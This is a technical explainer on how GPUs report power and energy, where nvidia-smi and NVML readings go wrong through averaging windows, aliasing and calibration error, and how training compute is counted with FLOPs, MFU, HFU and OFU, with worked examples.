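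Opening the context had a much larger effect on power because the driver raised the SM clock, from 345 to 1,980 MHz on the H100, and held it there. This probably explains most of the extra power that Lei and colleagues found in an idle L40S with a program loaded. A driver setting that prevents the clock increase cut an H100's power draw from 128 watts to 73, the same as with no program loaded, even though 16 GB of memory remained reserved.

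Moving data takes far more energy than holding it. Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, measured the current in 36 stacks of HBM2, an older generation. The average was 273 milliamps when idle, 697 when refreshing as fast as the memory allowed (much more often than in normal operation), and 2,881 when reading continuously.

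They also ran a program that read data at 4.52 terabytes per second on three H200s, a version of the H100 with newer and larger memory. The memory drew up to 248 watts, about 35 per cent of the GPU's 700-watt limit. Dividing the power by the number of bits per second gives the energy of a read:

248 W ÷ (4.52 × 10¹² bytes/s × 8 bits/byte) ≈ 6.9 picojoules per bit

This includes the memory's background power. At that rate, reading the 112 GB of model states from the earlier example once takes about 25 milliseconds and 6 joules. An H200 that read them repeatedly would draw nearly 250 watts for memory, whereas Vadari's results suggest that leaving them untouched would add almost nothing to an idle GPU's power draw.

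The energy per bit also varies slightly with the data being moved. Olgun and colleagues found that HBM2 drew 29 per cent more current on average when the data pattern made the signals on its internal wiring switch more often. Even an exact count of bytes moved would therefore give only an approximate figure for memory energy. Some GPUs report memory power separately, and nvidia-smi displays it. Olgun and colleagues used this reading for the H200s.

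### Checking whether a job fits

The memory reading helps users choose hardware and settings. The Kempner Institute tells its users that spare memory leaves room for a larger batch, and that running close to the limit risks an out-of-memory error. It recommends using PyTorch's peak allocated figure as a job's true memory footprint.

You can use two short trials to estimate how large a batch will fit in memory. Suppose a job on an 80 GB GPU peaks at 50 GB with two sequences of text and 58 GB with four. Each sequence then adds about 4 GB, and everything else takes 42 GB. Eight sequences would need about 74 GB, which leaves 6 GB for the CUDA context, communication buffers and fragmentation. Ten would fail because they would need about 82 GB, which is more than the GPU has.

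The trials should use the longest sequences in the job, because activations take up more memory as sequences get longer. A run that fits in memory on short texts can still run out on a batch of long ones.

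## How does a GPU record its power, and how wrong can the reading be?

A GPU board measures its power draw with a shunt resistor, which has a very small, precisely known resistance and sits in the path of the incoming current. A monitoring chip measures the slight voltage drop that the current causes across the resistor. Dividing the drop by the resistance gives the current, and multiplying the current by the supply voltage gives the power. For example, on a board with a 12-volt supply and a 1-milliohm resistor, a drop of 25 millivolts means 25 amps, or 300 watts.

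Firmware on the GPU averages these measurements over a short time, called the averaging window, and publishes a new figure at a regular interval, called the update period. The driver passes the latest figure to NVML, and nvidia-smi prints it. A program that reads the power several times within one update period gets the same figure each time.

Both the resistor and the averaging window can introduce errors. If the resistor's true resistance is 5 per cent above its nominal value, every reading is 5 per cent too high. If the averaging window misses part of a job or includes time before the job began, the reading may be accurate for the window but not for the job.

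### Average, instantaneous and module power

NVIDIA's standard request for a GPU's board power returns either a one-second average or the latest measurement, which NVIDIA calls "instantaneous", depending on the GPU model. According to NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025), the request returns the average on the Ampere generation and newer, except on GA100, the chip in the A100. It returns the instantaneous value on GA100 and on chips older than Ampere. The same request therefore gives the latest measurement on an A100 but a one-second average on an H100.

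The reading can also depend on the driver version. On the RTX 3090 and most other Ampere cards, drivers from before March 2023 reported power averaged over one second. Driver 530 switched to a 100-millisecond average. Later drivers went back to one second and offered the 100-millisecond average as a separate option. Two measurements of a short job on the same card can therefore differ just because someone updated the driver between them.

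Hopper and newer data-centre products can also report the power of a module, which combines a GPU with an NVIDIA CPU and other components. In sample output from NVIDIA's *Power and Thermals*, a guide to systems with its Grace CPU, the GPU draws 77.61 watts and the whole module 147.49 watts, so a script that read the module's figure by mistake would overstate the GPU's power by 90 per cent.

### Finding the update period and averaging window

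NVIDIA's definitions leave out how often the reading updates and how long a period an "instantaneous" measurement covers. Researchers worked out both by experiment on more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs from 12 generations, ending with Hopper.

Their test program produces a square wave of power by alternating between running a simple kernel for a set time and leaving the GPU idle. The kernel repeatedly multiplies, adds and divides the same numbers. The number of repetitions determines how long each burst lasts, and the share of SMs the kernel occupies determines how much power it draws. The researchers had physical access to 20 of the GPUs and could compare their readings with those from an external power meter.

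The update period was measured by running a square-wave load that repeated every 20 milliseconds and timing how long each power reading stayed the same. It was typically 20 milliseconds on a V100 and 101 milliseconds on an A100.

They then ran a single six-second burst to see how quickly the reading responded. On all but the oldest cards, the instantaneous option jumped to the new level at the next update. The one-second average rose in a straight line over one second. If a GPU goes from 100 watts to 500, this option shows 300 watts half a second later. For a job that lasts a quarter of a second, the reading mostly reflects what the GPU was doing before the job started.

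To find the averaging window, the researchers made the square wave repeat every 100 milliseconds, matching the update period. A reading averaged over the full 100 milliseconds always includes equal amounts of high and low power, so it should stay flat at the halfway level. The RTX 3090's instantaneous reading stayed flat, but the A100's rose and fell, so each A100 reading must have covered only part of the period.

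To find out how long a window each reading covers, they averaged the known power curve over a trial window and adjusted its length until the simulated readings matched the real ones. The best fit for the A100 was 25 milliseconds. Using the programmed square wave instead of the meter's data worked nearly as well, so they could also test GPUs in distant data centres.

| GPU | Reading | Update period | Averaging window |
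|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | Standard | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| A100 | Standard | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| RTX 3090 | Instantaneous | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| RTX 3090 | Average | 100 ms | 1,000 ms |
| H100 | Instantaneous | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| H100 | Average (the default) | 100 ms | 1,000 ms |

On an A100, and on an H100 with the instantaneous option, each reading covers 25 milliseconds out of every 100. Power drawn in the other 75 milliseconds does not affect the reading.

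### Aliasing

Gaps like these can cause aliasing, in which a regular pattern in the load lines up with the regular timing of the readings and produces a false result. Suppose a GPU repeats a cycle of 100 milliseconds, drawing 600 watts for 25 milliseconds and 200 watts for the remaining 75. Its true average power is:

(25 × 600 + 75 × 200) ÷ 100 = 300 W

A 25-millisecond window that opens every 100 milliseconds falls at the same point in every cycle, so the reading depends on where that point is.

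| Position of the window | Reading | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely in the high part | 600 W | +100% |
| 10 ms in the high part, 15 ms in the low part | 360 W | +20% |
| Entirely in the low part | 200 W | −33% |

In each case the reading is steady, so users see no sign of a problem. They cannot choose the position, because the GPU starts its measuring cycle when it boots. Half of all possible positions fall entirely in the low part. Averaging the readings from every position would give the correct 300 watts, but a single run measures from only one position.

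If the cycle lasts 101 milliseconds instead, the window moves 1 millisecond through the cycle with each reading. The monitor then shows 200 watts for about five seconds, climbs to 600 and falls back over the next five, then repeats the pattern. The load switches between high and low about ten times a second, so the slow wave comes only from the sampling. But the average over the whole ten-second pattern is almost exactly right, because the window has passed over every part of the cycle.

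The researchers used the same principle to correct their measurements. They inserted 25-millisecond pauses between groups of repetitions so that the window fell on a different part of the cycle each time. In the 100-millisecond example, if the first window overlapped the high part for 10 milliseconds, it would give 360 watts, and the other three positions would give 440, 200 and 200. The four readings average 300 watts.

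On a real A100 running a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds, energy measurements varied between trials with a standard deviation of up to 30 per cent. Adding four or eight pauses reduced this to below 5 per cent.

### The calibration error

Even under a steady load, the reading is slightly wrong. The researchers held an RTX 3090 at seven power levels, from idle to maximum, and compared nvidia-smi with the external meter eight times at each. Plotted against each other, the two sets of readings fell almost exactly on a straight line, but its slope was not 1, so the error was a percentage of the power rather than a fixed number of watts. On most of the GPUs they could check, the error was within about 5 per cent either way.

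According to the researchers, NVIDIA's documentation at the time gave the accuracy as plus or minus 5 watts. At the 700-watt limit of an H100 SXM, a 5 per cent error is 35 watts. NVIDIA's 2025 reference guide gives a margin of 5 per cent, but only for Fermi and Kepler, two generations from the early 2010s, and gives no figure for newer GPUs.

The error followed no pattern by model or manufacturer, and the researchers attribute it to ordinary variation in the resistors. It matters much less for comparisons on a single card, where a change of settings that lowers power by 3 per cent should lower the reading by about 3 per cent. But if one card reads 5 per cent high and another reads 5 per cent low, their readings would differ by more than 10 per cent even when both draw the same power.

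Correcting a card's readings requires an external meter, which few users have. Enskat and Wiesner used on-board readings as their reference for power and checked them against wall power on two of their devices. They note that external meters can be more accurate but need dedicated equipment and do not scale easily to large clusters.

### Measuring short jobs

In tests on nine real programs, running each program once and taking the readings at face value gave an average energy error of 39.27 per cent, with errors of about 70 per cent in the worst cases. The programs included matrix multiplication, image compression and three neural networks, among them BERT.

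They then followed a protocol based on their findings:

1. Run the program 32 times in a row, or for at least five seconds. If the averaging window is shorter than the update period, insert eight evenly spaced pauses.
2. Carry out four separate trials, with a random delay before each new one.
3. Discard the readings from the period when the reported power is still rising, and shift the rest earlier to line up with the GPU's activity.

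The average error fell to 4.89 per cent. The energy figures were 4.5 to 4.7 per cent low on the RTX 3090 and 5.4 per cent low on the A100, in line with each card's error under a steady load. Nearly all of the remaining error was therefore calibration error, which correcting for each card's own slope would have removed.

People who study individual kernels have to take similar precautions. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents an external measuring device, reports that researchers have had to make their kernels run several orders of magnitude longer because power readings are slow and averaged. *Kareus* (2026), a system for reducing the energy of large-model training, measures small parts of a training step by repeating each one for five seconds. It then lets the GPU cool for five seconds, because leftover heat would change the power draw in the next measurement. With preparation included,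 each test takes about 13 seconds.

Reading the GPU's energy counter before and after the job also avoids the one-second average. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) does this for short phases of text generation.

### Why the timing errors fade in a long run

The 39 per cent error comes from running short programs once, so it is not a guide to the error in a training run that lasts for days. An H100 that draws 600 watts on average for ten days uses 144 kWh, or 518 million joules. The delay in the one-second average can cause an error of at most about 600 joules at the start of the run and the same at the end, each about one part in a million of the total.

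Gaps between readings also matter less over time. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing power swings, big clusters may shed 80 to 95 per cent of their load in a fraction of a second, every few seconds, as GPUs finish an iteration together. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives the interval between such swings as one second to tens of seconds, so a GPU that updates its reading every 100 milliseconds provides at least ten readings per swing.

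Power also changes within those 100 milliseconds, as one kernel follows another. Training steps vary slightly in length, however, so the averaging window should fall on different kernels each time. If individual readings scatter around the true mean with a standard deviation of 200 watts, and each is independent of the others, the standard error of their average is 200 divided by the square root of the number of readings:

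| Length of run | Readings | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, a reading every 100 ms | 100 | 20 W |
| 1 hour, a reading every 100 ms | 36,000 | 1 W |
| 10 days, a reading every 100 ms | 8.6 million | 0.07 W |
| 10 days, a reading every minute | 14,400 | 1.7 W |

Real readings are not fully independent, so the true errors will be somewhat larger, but even one reading a minute is probably enough for a ten-day run.

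Recording for longer does not reduce the error if a script records the power once per training step, always at the same point in the step. Suppose each step has 3.2 seconds of arithmetic at 650 watts, followed by 0.8 seconds of communication at 250 watts. The true average is 570 watts, but a script that reads the one-second average at the end of each step gets 330 watts every time. Running the power logger on its own timer, separate from the training loop, avoids this.

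The calibration error doesn't shrink over a longer run either. A card that reads 5 per cent low still misses 5 per cent of the energy after ten days, or 7.2 of 144 kWh. Using many GPUs may help, because some cards read high and others low. If the errors are independent and typically about 3 per cent, the error in the total for 1,024 GPUs is about 0.1 per cent. But the researchers warn that the errors may not cancel. If a batch of boards has resistors that all err in the same direction, the cluster's total will be off by about the same percentage as a single card's reading.

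### Three clocks on AMD hardware

AMD's GPUs have similar problems. In *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes*, McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues (2026) split a reading into three stages: the sensor takes a measurement, the driver publishes it, and a monitoring tool reads the published value. Each stage runs on its own schedule. Reading the value does not trigger a new measurement, so it may already be out of date when the tool reads it.

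Researchers ran square-wave loads on 512 MI250X GPUs in Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and on 480 MI300A chips, which combine a CPU and GPU, in a cluster at the manufacturer HPE. When the load alternated between one second of work and one second of rest, the MI250X's power reading never reached the true maximum before the work stopped, because the reading needs a few seconds to settle. AMD does not document the period over which it averages the reading. The MI300A's reading settled in about half a second.

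To decide which readings to trust, McDaniel and colleagues define a confidence window for each phase of a program. It leaves out the sensor's delay and rise time at the start of the phase, and its delay and fall time at the end:

from (start + delay + rise time) to (end − delay − fall time)

If power readings are delayed by 0.1 seconds and take 0.5 seconds each to rise and fall, a five-second phase has 3.8 seconds of trustworthy readings, and a one-second phase has none.

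The energy counter, which both chips refresh about every millisecond, gave much sharper results. Dividing the change in energy by the time between two readings gives the power, so a rise of 1.5 joules in 3 milliseconds means 500 watts. Power calculated this way followed the start and end of each burst closely.

The slowest of the three stages then set the limit. The energy counter was fast enough, but the monitoring tool had to read and record 24 sensors on each node and could not keep up. It began to miss changes in the load at intervals below about 4 milliseconds on the MI250X, and at longer intervals on the MI300A. Each node also has sensors from Cray, HPE's supercomputer brand, which measure power outside the GPU package. For these, the driver was the slowest stage. It refreshes their values only every 100 milliseconds, so a tool that reads them more often gets copies of the old value.

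The sensors also differ in which components they measure. The MI250X has two processor dies but reports one figure for both, and the MI300A reports one figure for its CPU, GPU and memory combined. On the HPE cluster, two of the four MI300As in each node share a power supply line with a network card, which adds a constant 30 watts to their Cray readings.

On Frontier, the Cray readings were about 9 per cent higher than the power calculated from the GPU's own energy counter. McDaniel and colleagues attribute the gap to power lost in voltage conversion between the two measuring points, so both sensors could be accurate.

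### Grace Hopper and Blackwell

The newest product in the tests of more than 70 GPUs was the GH200, a module with a Hopper GPU and a Grace CPU. Its instantaneous reading was consistently higher than its average reading, even under a steady load, when the two should agree. When the researchers ran work on the CPU alone, on the GPU alone and then on both, the "instantaneous GPU power" rose whenever the CPU was busy. That reading therefore evidently included the CPU and probably its memory, while the average reading covered only the GPU. The measurement window had also become shorter, covering 20 milliseconds of GPU activity in every 100.

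NVML also offers a history of recent power samples, which the driver keeps in a buffer. NVIDIA's sample output for a Grace Hopper module lists 119 samples over 2.36 seconds, or about one every 20 milliseconds. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) used this history to record power at that rate. The history may fill the gaps between ordinary readings if each sample covers its full 20 milliseconds.

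Sensor coverage has changed again on newer hardware. On the GB200, which pairs a Grace CPU with two Blackwell GPUs, NVIDIA notes that the CPU's power figure now includes some regulator power that Grace Hopper counted only in the module total. Comparing CPU power across the two generations would therefore be misleading. On the GB10, a small Grace Blackwell chip, *The Energy Blind Spot* (2026) found detailed readings of clock speeds, temperatures and processor activity, but no power or energy reading for the CPU, the memory or the chip as a whole.

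There is still little evidence on the accuracy of Blackwell's GPU sensors. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) compared NVML with a wall-socket meter on an RTX 5080 desktop and found that wall power rose by 0.97 watts for each watt NVML reported, on top of a fixed 76 watts. The test covered only a consumer card, and its meter recorded once a second, which is too slow to reveal a 25-millisecond window.

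For the data-centre versions, *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) polled NVML 20 times a second on B200 and B300 servers. It recorded only one of the eight GPUs and assumed, without checking, that the other seven drew about the same power. Any calibration error in that one card carries over in full to an estimate for the whole server, because errors in different cards cannot cancel out.

Owners of a B200 can find its update period and averaging window by running the published square-wave program from the earlier tests. They don't need an external meter for this, but they do need one to find the calibration error.

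## How is the compute of a training run counted?

Developers usually calculate the number of operations in a training run instead of measuring it. A rough estimate needs only the number of parameters and the number of tokens.

### Six operations per parameter per token

Most of a language model's parameters are entries in matrices. For each token in the forward pass, the GPU multiplies each of these parameters by one number and adds the product to a running total. That is two FLOPs per parameter, so the forward pass of a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOPs per token.

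The backward pass needs about twice as many because, as noted earlier, it calculates gradients for both the inputs and the weights of each layer. Together the two passes take 6N FLOPs per token, and for D tokens the total is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this rule to study how models improve with size. Its N excludes the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers by looking up a row and so needs no multiplication. It also excludes the output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary and does need a large multiplication. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes the output layer. Whether to include it matters most for small models. *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training software written by AI agents, counted the operations of each part separately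 and found that the output layer made up 14 per cent of the total in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 4 per cent in one with 8 billion.

For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of parameters that each token uses, called active parameters. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, uses the total number if the active number is unavailable. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23.4 billion per token, so this substitution would inflate its compute count 21-fold.

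### The attention term

Attention compares each token with others in the same sequence and combines information from them. The multiplications that do this involve no parameters, so the 6N rule does not count them, and their number grows with the length of the sequence.

Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, derive the missing term. Suppose a model has L layers, represents each token by h numbers and reads sequences of s tokens. In each layer, comparing one token with the sequence takes 2sh FLOPs and combining the information takes another 2sh. The backward pass doubles that again, which makes 12sh per layer in all:

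FLOPs per token ≈ 6N + 12 × L × h × s

*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) applies this formula to a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers, h = 4,096 and sequences of 8,192 tokens. The parameters account for 45.0 billion FLOPs per token and attention for 12.9 billion, or 22 per cent of the total.

However, each token in a language model attends only to itself and the tokens before it, which on average make up about half the sequence, and efficient kernels skip most of the computation for the rest. He and colleagues therefore count half of the attention term. Doing the same for Hu's model would lower the total from 57.9 to 51.5 billion FLOPs per token without any change to the run. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) identifies the treatment of attention as the most important discrepancy between published counting methods.

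In a standard design, the full attention term adds a fraction s/6h to the parameter term, where s is the sequence length in tokens and h is the model's hidden size. GPT-3 had h = 12,288 and read 2,048 tokens at a time, so attention added less than 3 per cent. He and colleagues used sequences of 4,096 tokens and counted only half of the attention term. They put attention at 6 per cent of the total for their 8-billion-parameter model and 19 per cent for their small model. The 6N rule is a good approximation for large models on short sequences, but it can substantially undercount compute for small models or long documents.

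### Model and hardware FLOPs

As a formula, the model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) introduced earlier is:

MFU = (tokens per second per GPU × FLOPs per token) ÷ peak FLOP/s per GPU

In 16-bit arithmetic, Hu's model processed 18,812 tokens per second on each GPU of a GB200 system. At 57.9 billion FLOPs per token, that is 1,089 trillion useful FLOP/s, or 43.6 per cent of the peak of 2,500 trillion. This percentage is the model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). Counting only half of the attention term would lower the MFU to 38.7 per cent at the same speed.

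MFU needs no hardware counter. Enskat and Wiesner can therefore calculate it in a simulator, where they test it as a predictor of power.

Hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU) is calculated from the operations the GPU actually performs, including any it repeats to save memory (recomputation). Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) uses only model FLOPs, which Korthikanti and colleagues define as the operations needed for one forward and one backward pass, regardless of implementation. With full recomputation, HFU is therefore about a third higher than MFU.

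In their tests, a training step of a 530-billion-parameter model on 280 A100s took 49.05 seconds with full recomputation, and 37.83 seconds when they limited recomputation to part of the attention and spread more of the activations across the GPUs. The faster version had an MFU of 56.0 per cent and an HFU of 57.0 per cent. The step times imply that the slower version had an MFU of about 43 per cent and an HFU of about 58 per cent. Someone comparing only HFU would see almost no difference, although the slower version used 30 per cent more GPU-hours for the same training.

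### Which peak belongs in the denominator

A GPU has several peak speeds, and an MFU figure means little unless the reader knows which one the developer used. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, tells its customers to use the dense peak for the precision they train in. NVIDIA also publishes a peak "with sparsity", which is twice as high but applies only when half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a fixed pattern. Ordinary training doesn't meet this condition.

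Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, calculate the H100's dense 16-bit peak from its hardware. Each of its 132 SMs can perform 4,096 FLOPs per clock cycle, and the Tensor Cores run at up to 1,830 MHz for this kind of arithmetic:

132 × 4,096 × 1.83 × 10⁹ = 989 trillion FLOP/s

The rest of the SM can run at 1,980 MHz. Using that clock would give a peak of 1,070 trillion operations per second, about 8 per cent too high. With 8-bit numbers the dense peak doubles to 1,978 trillion, which is also roughly the sparse peak for 16-bit numbers, so it is easy to take the wrong figure from a data sheet.

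Figures for whole systems must also be divided by the number of GPUs. NVIDIA lists 360,000 trillion sparse 16-bit FLOP/s for a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs. Hu divides this by 72, and then by two to convert from sparse to dense, to get 2,500 trillion per GPU.

If a run mixes precisions, Pedersen and colleagues combine the peaks according to how long each share of the work would take at full speed:

effective peak = total FLOPs ÷ sum of (FLOPs at each precision ÷ peak at that precision)

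Suppose an H100 does half of its FLOPs in 16-bit arithmetic and half in 8-bit. Its effective peak is 1,319 trillion FLOP/s, below the 1,484 trillion simple average of the two peaks, because the 16-bit half takes twice as long as the 8-bit half.

MFU can rise without training getting faster if its denominator, the effective peak speed, falls. NVIDIA researchers saw this while training a language model on 6,144 GB200 GPUs with a mixture of 4-, 8- and 16-bit arithmetic. During some periods of debugging, they switched to 16-bit only. Training speed in FLOP/s stayed roughly constant, but MFU rose because the effective peak was lower.

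### From FLOPs to GPU-hours

Take a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of text. By the simple rule, training requires:

6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹² = 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs

At 40 per cent MFU, an H100 performs about 396 trillion useful FLOPs per second. Dividing the total FLOPs by that speed gives 212 million GPU-seconds, or about 59,000 GPU-hours. At 20 per cent MFU, the same training takes about 118,000 GPU-hours. With 1,024 GPUs, the first run would finish in 2.4 days and the second in 4.8. Both runs perform the same number of operations, but a customer who pays by the GPU-hour would pay twice as much for the second.

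An MFU of 20 per cent is not unusual. Pedersen and colleagues found that MFU averaged about 20 per cent over two weeks across a group of NVIDIA's internal clusters, below the 35 to 50 per cent they consider healthy.

The FLOP count and the MFU have to follow the same conventions. If the 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, h = 4,096 and sequences of 4,096 tokens, half of the attention term adds about 8 per cent to the total. Combining a count that includes attention with an MFU that excludes it would overstate the GPU-hours by about 8 per cent. Using the sparse peak with an MFU based on the dense peak would halve the estimate to about 29,500 GPU-hours.

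MFU also usually describes only the time when training is running. Reflection used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days to train Beam, or 3.2 million GPU-hours, though the cluster did other work for 1.7 of those days. Training on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. At the 21 per cent MFU measured in steady operation, and a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOPs per second per GPU, that would take only 2.0 million GPU-hours.

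Restarts explain much of the gap. The job restarted 103 times after interruptions and typically took 34 minutes each time to return to 90 per cent of its normal MFU, so MFU averaged 18 per cent over all the steps. Only 77 per cent of the elapsed time went into steps that contributed to the final model, a share that engineers call goodput. Multiplying 18 per cent by 77 per cent gives about 14 per cent of peak over the whole period, close to the 13 per cent calculated from the FLOPs and the GPU-hours.

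### Overall FLOP Utilization

Calculating MFU requires a correct formula for each model and software that reports the speed. In NVIDIA's review, only about a fifth of the workloads reported it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore propose Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU), which comes from two hardware readings:

OFU = Tensor Core activity × (actual clock ÷ maximum clock)

Tensor Core activity is the share of cycles in which the Tensor Cores are working. The clock ratio corrects for a GPU running below its top speed, which completes fewer cycles per second. If an H100's Tensor Cores are active in 40 per cent of cycles and its clock runs at 1,464 MHz out of a maximum of 1,830 MHz, OFU is 32 per cent.

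The activity counter averages over the whole interval between readings, but each clock reading is a single sample. On an H100 running one large multiplication continuously, the clock varied between about 1,200 and 1,560 MHz. These variations largely average out. In a 50-minute test on a GB200, readings every 30 seconds kept the sampling error below about 0.2 percentage points.

Padding causes a larger error. The software cuts each matrix into tiles and fills the incomplete ones with zeros, which the Tensor Cores then multiply like any other numbers. If the tiles are 256 wide, a matrix 4,100 wide needs 17 of them, so the GPU processes it as if it were 4,352 wide, which is about 6 per cent more work. OFU includes this extra work.

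Pedersen and colleagues tested OFU on 3,500 matrix multiplications of random sizes, for which they knew the exact number of useful FLOPs. They covered seven combinations of GPU and number format. Unadjusted OFU was within 2 percentage points of the true MFU for between 44 and 96 per cent of the multiplications, depending on the combination. After they corrected for padding, the range was 95 to 100 per cent. The correction requires knowing each matrix's size and profiling the multiplication, so they record unadjusted OFU for real training jobs.

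They then compared OFU with reported MFU for 608 training jobs on between 8 and 5,888 H100s. The correlation was only 0.53. Among the jobs with the largest disagreements, they found two errors in how Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training framework, counted FLOPs. Excluding the 82 affected jobs raised the correlation to 0.78, which may somewhat overstate the agreement because they looked for errors where the two measures disagreed most. The measures still differed by more than 10 percentage points on 17 per cent of the remaining jobs. They agreed better on large jobs, with average differences below 5 points for every group of jobs that used 768 GPUs or more.

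The table shows both errors, along with a third job in which recomputation caused the disagreement.

| Job | Reported MFU | OFU | Cause | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts model on 288 H100s | 54.27% | 25.58% | The framework counted the experts as if they worked on lists of 2,048 numbers, but the lists had only 512 | 18.45% |
| Language model with several kinds of layer | 24.51% | 15.56% | The framework counted every layer as attention plus a full-sized network | About 18% in later runs of a similar model, with OFU just under 19% |
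| Image and video model on 256 GB200s | 26% | 34% | The framework left out the recomputed forward pass | 33% |

The mixture-of-experts job had looked like one of the most efficient in NVIDIA's fleet because the framework had counted about three times as many FLOPs as the model needed. Correcting the formula still left a 7-point gap between MFU and OFU, which Pedersen and colleagues do not explain.

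By contrast, the MFU for the image and video job was not necessarily wrong. Under Korthikanti and colleagues' definitions, its MFU was 26 per cent and its HFU was 33 per cent. OFU is closer to HFU because the Tensor Cores are just as active when they repeat work as when they first do it.

OFU can also reveal waste in jobs for which nobody has calculated the FLOPs. A team training a robotics model on 256 H100s noticed that OFU was lower than expected, but needed a profiler to find the cause. Someone had left a debugging flag on in the shared code, which made PyTorch run an extra check through the CPUs every time the GPUs exchanged data. The Tensor Cores were idle for most of each step. When the team removed the flag, OFU rose 2.5 times. If the arithmetic per step stayed the same, the job would need about 40 per cent of the GPU-hours it needed before.

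### Where FLOPs fail as a measure of cost

The GPU time a FLOP takes can vary with its precision. Hu trained the same 8-billion-parameter model in several number formats, and the formula gives 57.9 billion FLOPs per token for all of them. At the speeds he measured, training on 160 billion tokens would take about 2,360 GPU-hours in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,170 with the fastest 4-bit method.

After 160 billion tokens, the fastest method's training loss, a measure of prediction error, was 6.5 per cent higher than the 16-bit run's. A variant that was 2 per cent slower had a loss 2.1 per cent higher. Hu ran each method only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

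Hu reports an MFU of 87.7 per cent for the fastest method, dividing by the 16-bit peak to make the runs comparable. A 4-bit run could exceed 100 per cent by this measure. The 4-bit peak is about four times as high, so dividing by it would give roughly 22 per cent. Since parts of the model still ran in 16-bit arithmetic, a properly weighted figure would lie between the two.

The FLOP count of a mixture-of-experts model leaves out the extra resources needed to store and update all the experts. CoreWeave notes that models with many small experts usually have a much lower MFU than dense models of similar size, because sending tokens to their experts takes time. On the same GPUs and for the same number of FLOPs, a mixture-of-experts model with Beam's MFU of 21 per cent would need nearly twice as many GPU-hours as a dense model with an MFU of 40 per cent.

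*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) describes a method for choosing a model when the cluster and training period are fixed. In this method, the FLOP budget depends on the model's design, because it is the cluster's peak FLOPs over that period multiplied by the MFU and goodput the design can achieve. Developers often start instead with a fixed FLOP budget and look for the best model that fits it.

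FLOP counts also leave out most of the work of moving data. Normalisation and the optimiser step add almost no FLOPs, but He and colleagues found that such memory-bound operations still take measurable time. At Reflection, the kernel for one kind of normalisation occupied so many streaming multiprocessors that it delayed communication between GPUs. Replacing it shortened each training step by 10 per cent without changing the model's FLOP count.

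Many small savings like these can add up. On 16 H100s, the AI agents in He and colleagues' study raised the MFU of the 0.5-billion-parameter model from 30.5 to 41.7 per cent, mainly by fusing kernels and overlapping communication with arithmetic. The model still needed the same number of FLOPs per token, but training it on a given amount of text took 27 per cent fewer GPU-hours. However, Tao and colleagues found that overlapping can slow the kernels involved so much that it loses more time than it saves.

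## Why does accurate power data still not show how much work was done?

A job that runs at 500 watts can use more energy than the same job at 700 watts if it takes long enough, as in the earlier example. Even a perfect power sensor would not reveal this, because power is only half of the calculation:

energy per token = power ÷ tokens per second

A GPU that draws 600 watts and processes 12,000 tokens per second uses 0.05 joules per token. If its speed halves and its power stays at 600 watts, it uses 0.1 joules per token. Power often changes much less than speed does. If the two always changed in proportion, every token would take the same energy and power would be a good measure of work.

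### How well utilisation and MFU predict power

Enskat and Wiesner tested how closely power follows GPU utilisation and MFU in almost 3,000 training runs, each on a single GPU. They wanted a way to estimate power in simulators, which predict how a planned run would perform and have no hardware to measure. *Quantifying the Energy Consumption and Carbon Emissions of LLM Inference via Simulations* (Özcan, Wiesner and colleagues, 2025) had already estimated power from MFU for text generation, but without comparing the estimates with measured power.

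The benchmark covered five NVIDIA cards and AMD's MI210. Every run used a single prompt, copied to fill the batch, so that loading data could not slow the GPU. Enskat and Wiesner varied the model (Qwen2.5, GPT-2 or DialoGPT, with at most 3 billion parameters), the number format, the batch size (seven values from 1 to 128) and the length of the text (512 or 2,048 tokens). This gave 126 combinations, or 84 on a card that lacks one of the three formats. They repeated each one four times and left clocks and power limits at their defaults.

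For each GPU, they then fitted one straight line predicting power from MFU and another predicting it from utilisation. R² is the share of the variation in power that a line accounts for.

| GPU | R² from MFU | R² from GPU utilisation | Average error using MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 11.0% |
| NVIDIA L40 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 7.8% |
| NVIDIA L4 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 3.5% |
| NVIDIA Quadro RTX 5000 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 12.5% |
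| NVIDIA RTX 4070 Ti | 0.68 | 0.67 | 12.5% |
| AMD MI210 | 0.77 | No fit possible | 13.7% |

In this test, GPU utilisation predicted power clearly better than MFU on the A100, about equally well on three other NVIDIA cards, and worse only on the L4. Its predictions also had fewer very large errors on most of the NVIDIA cards.

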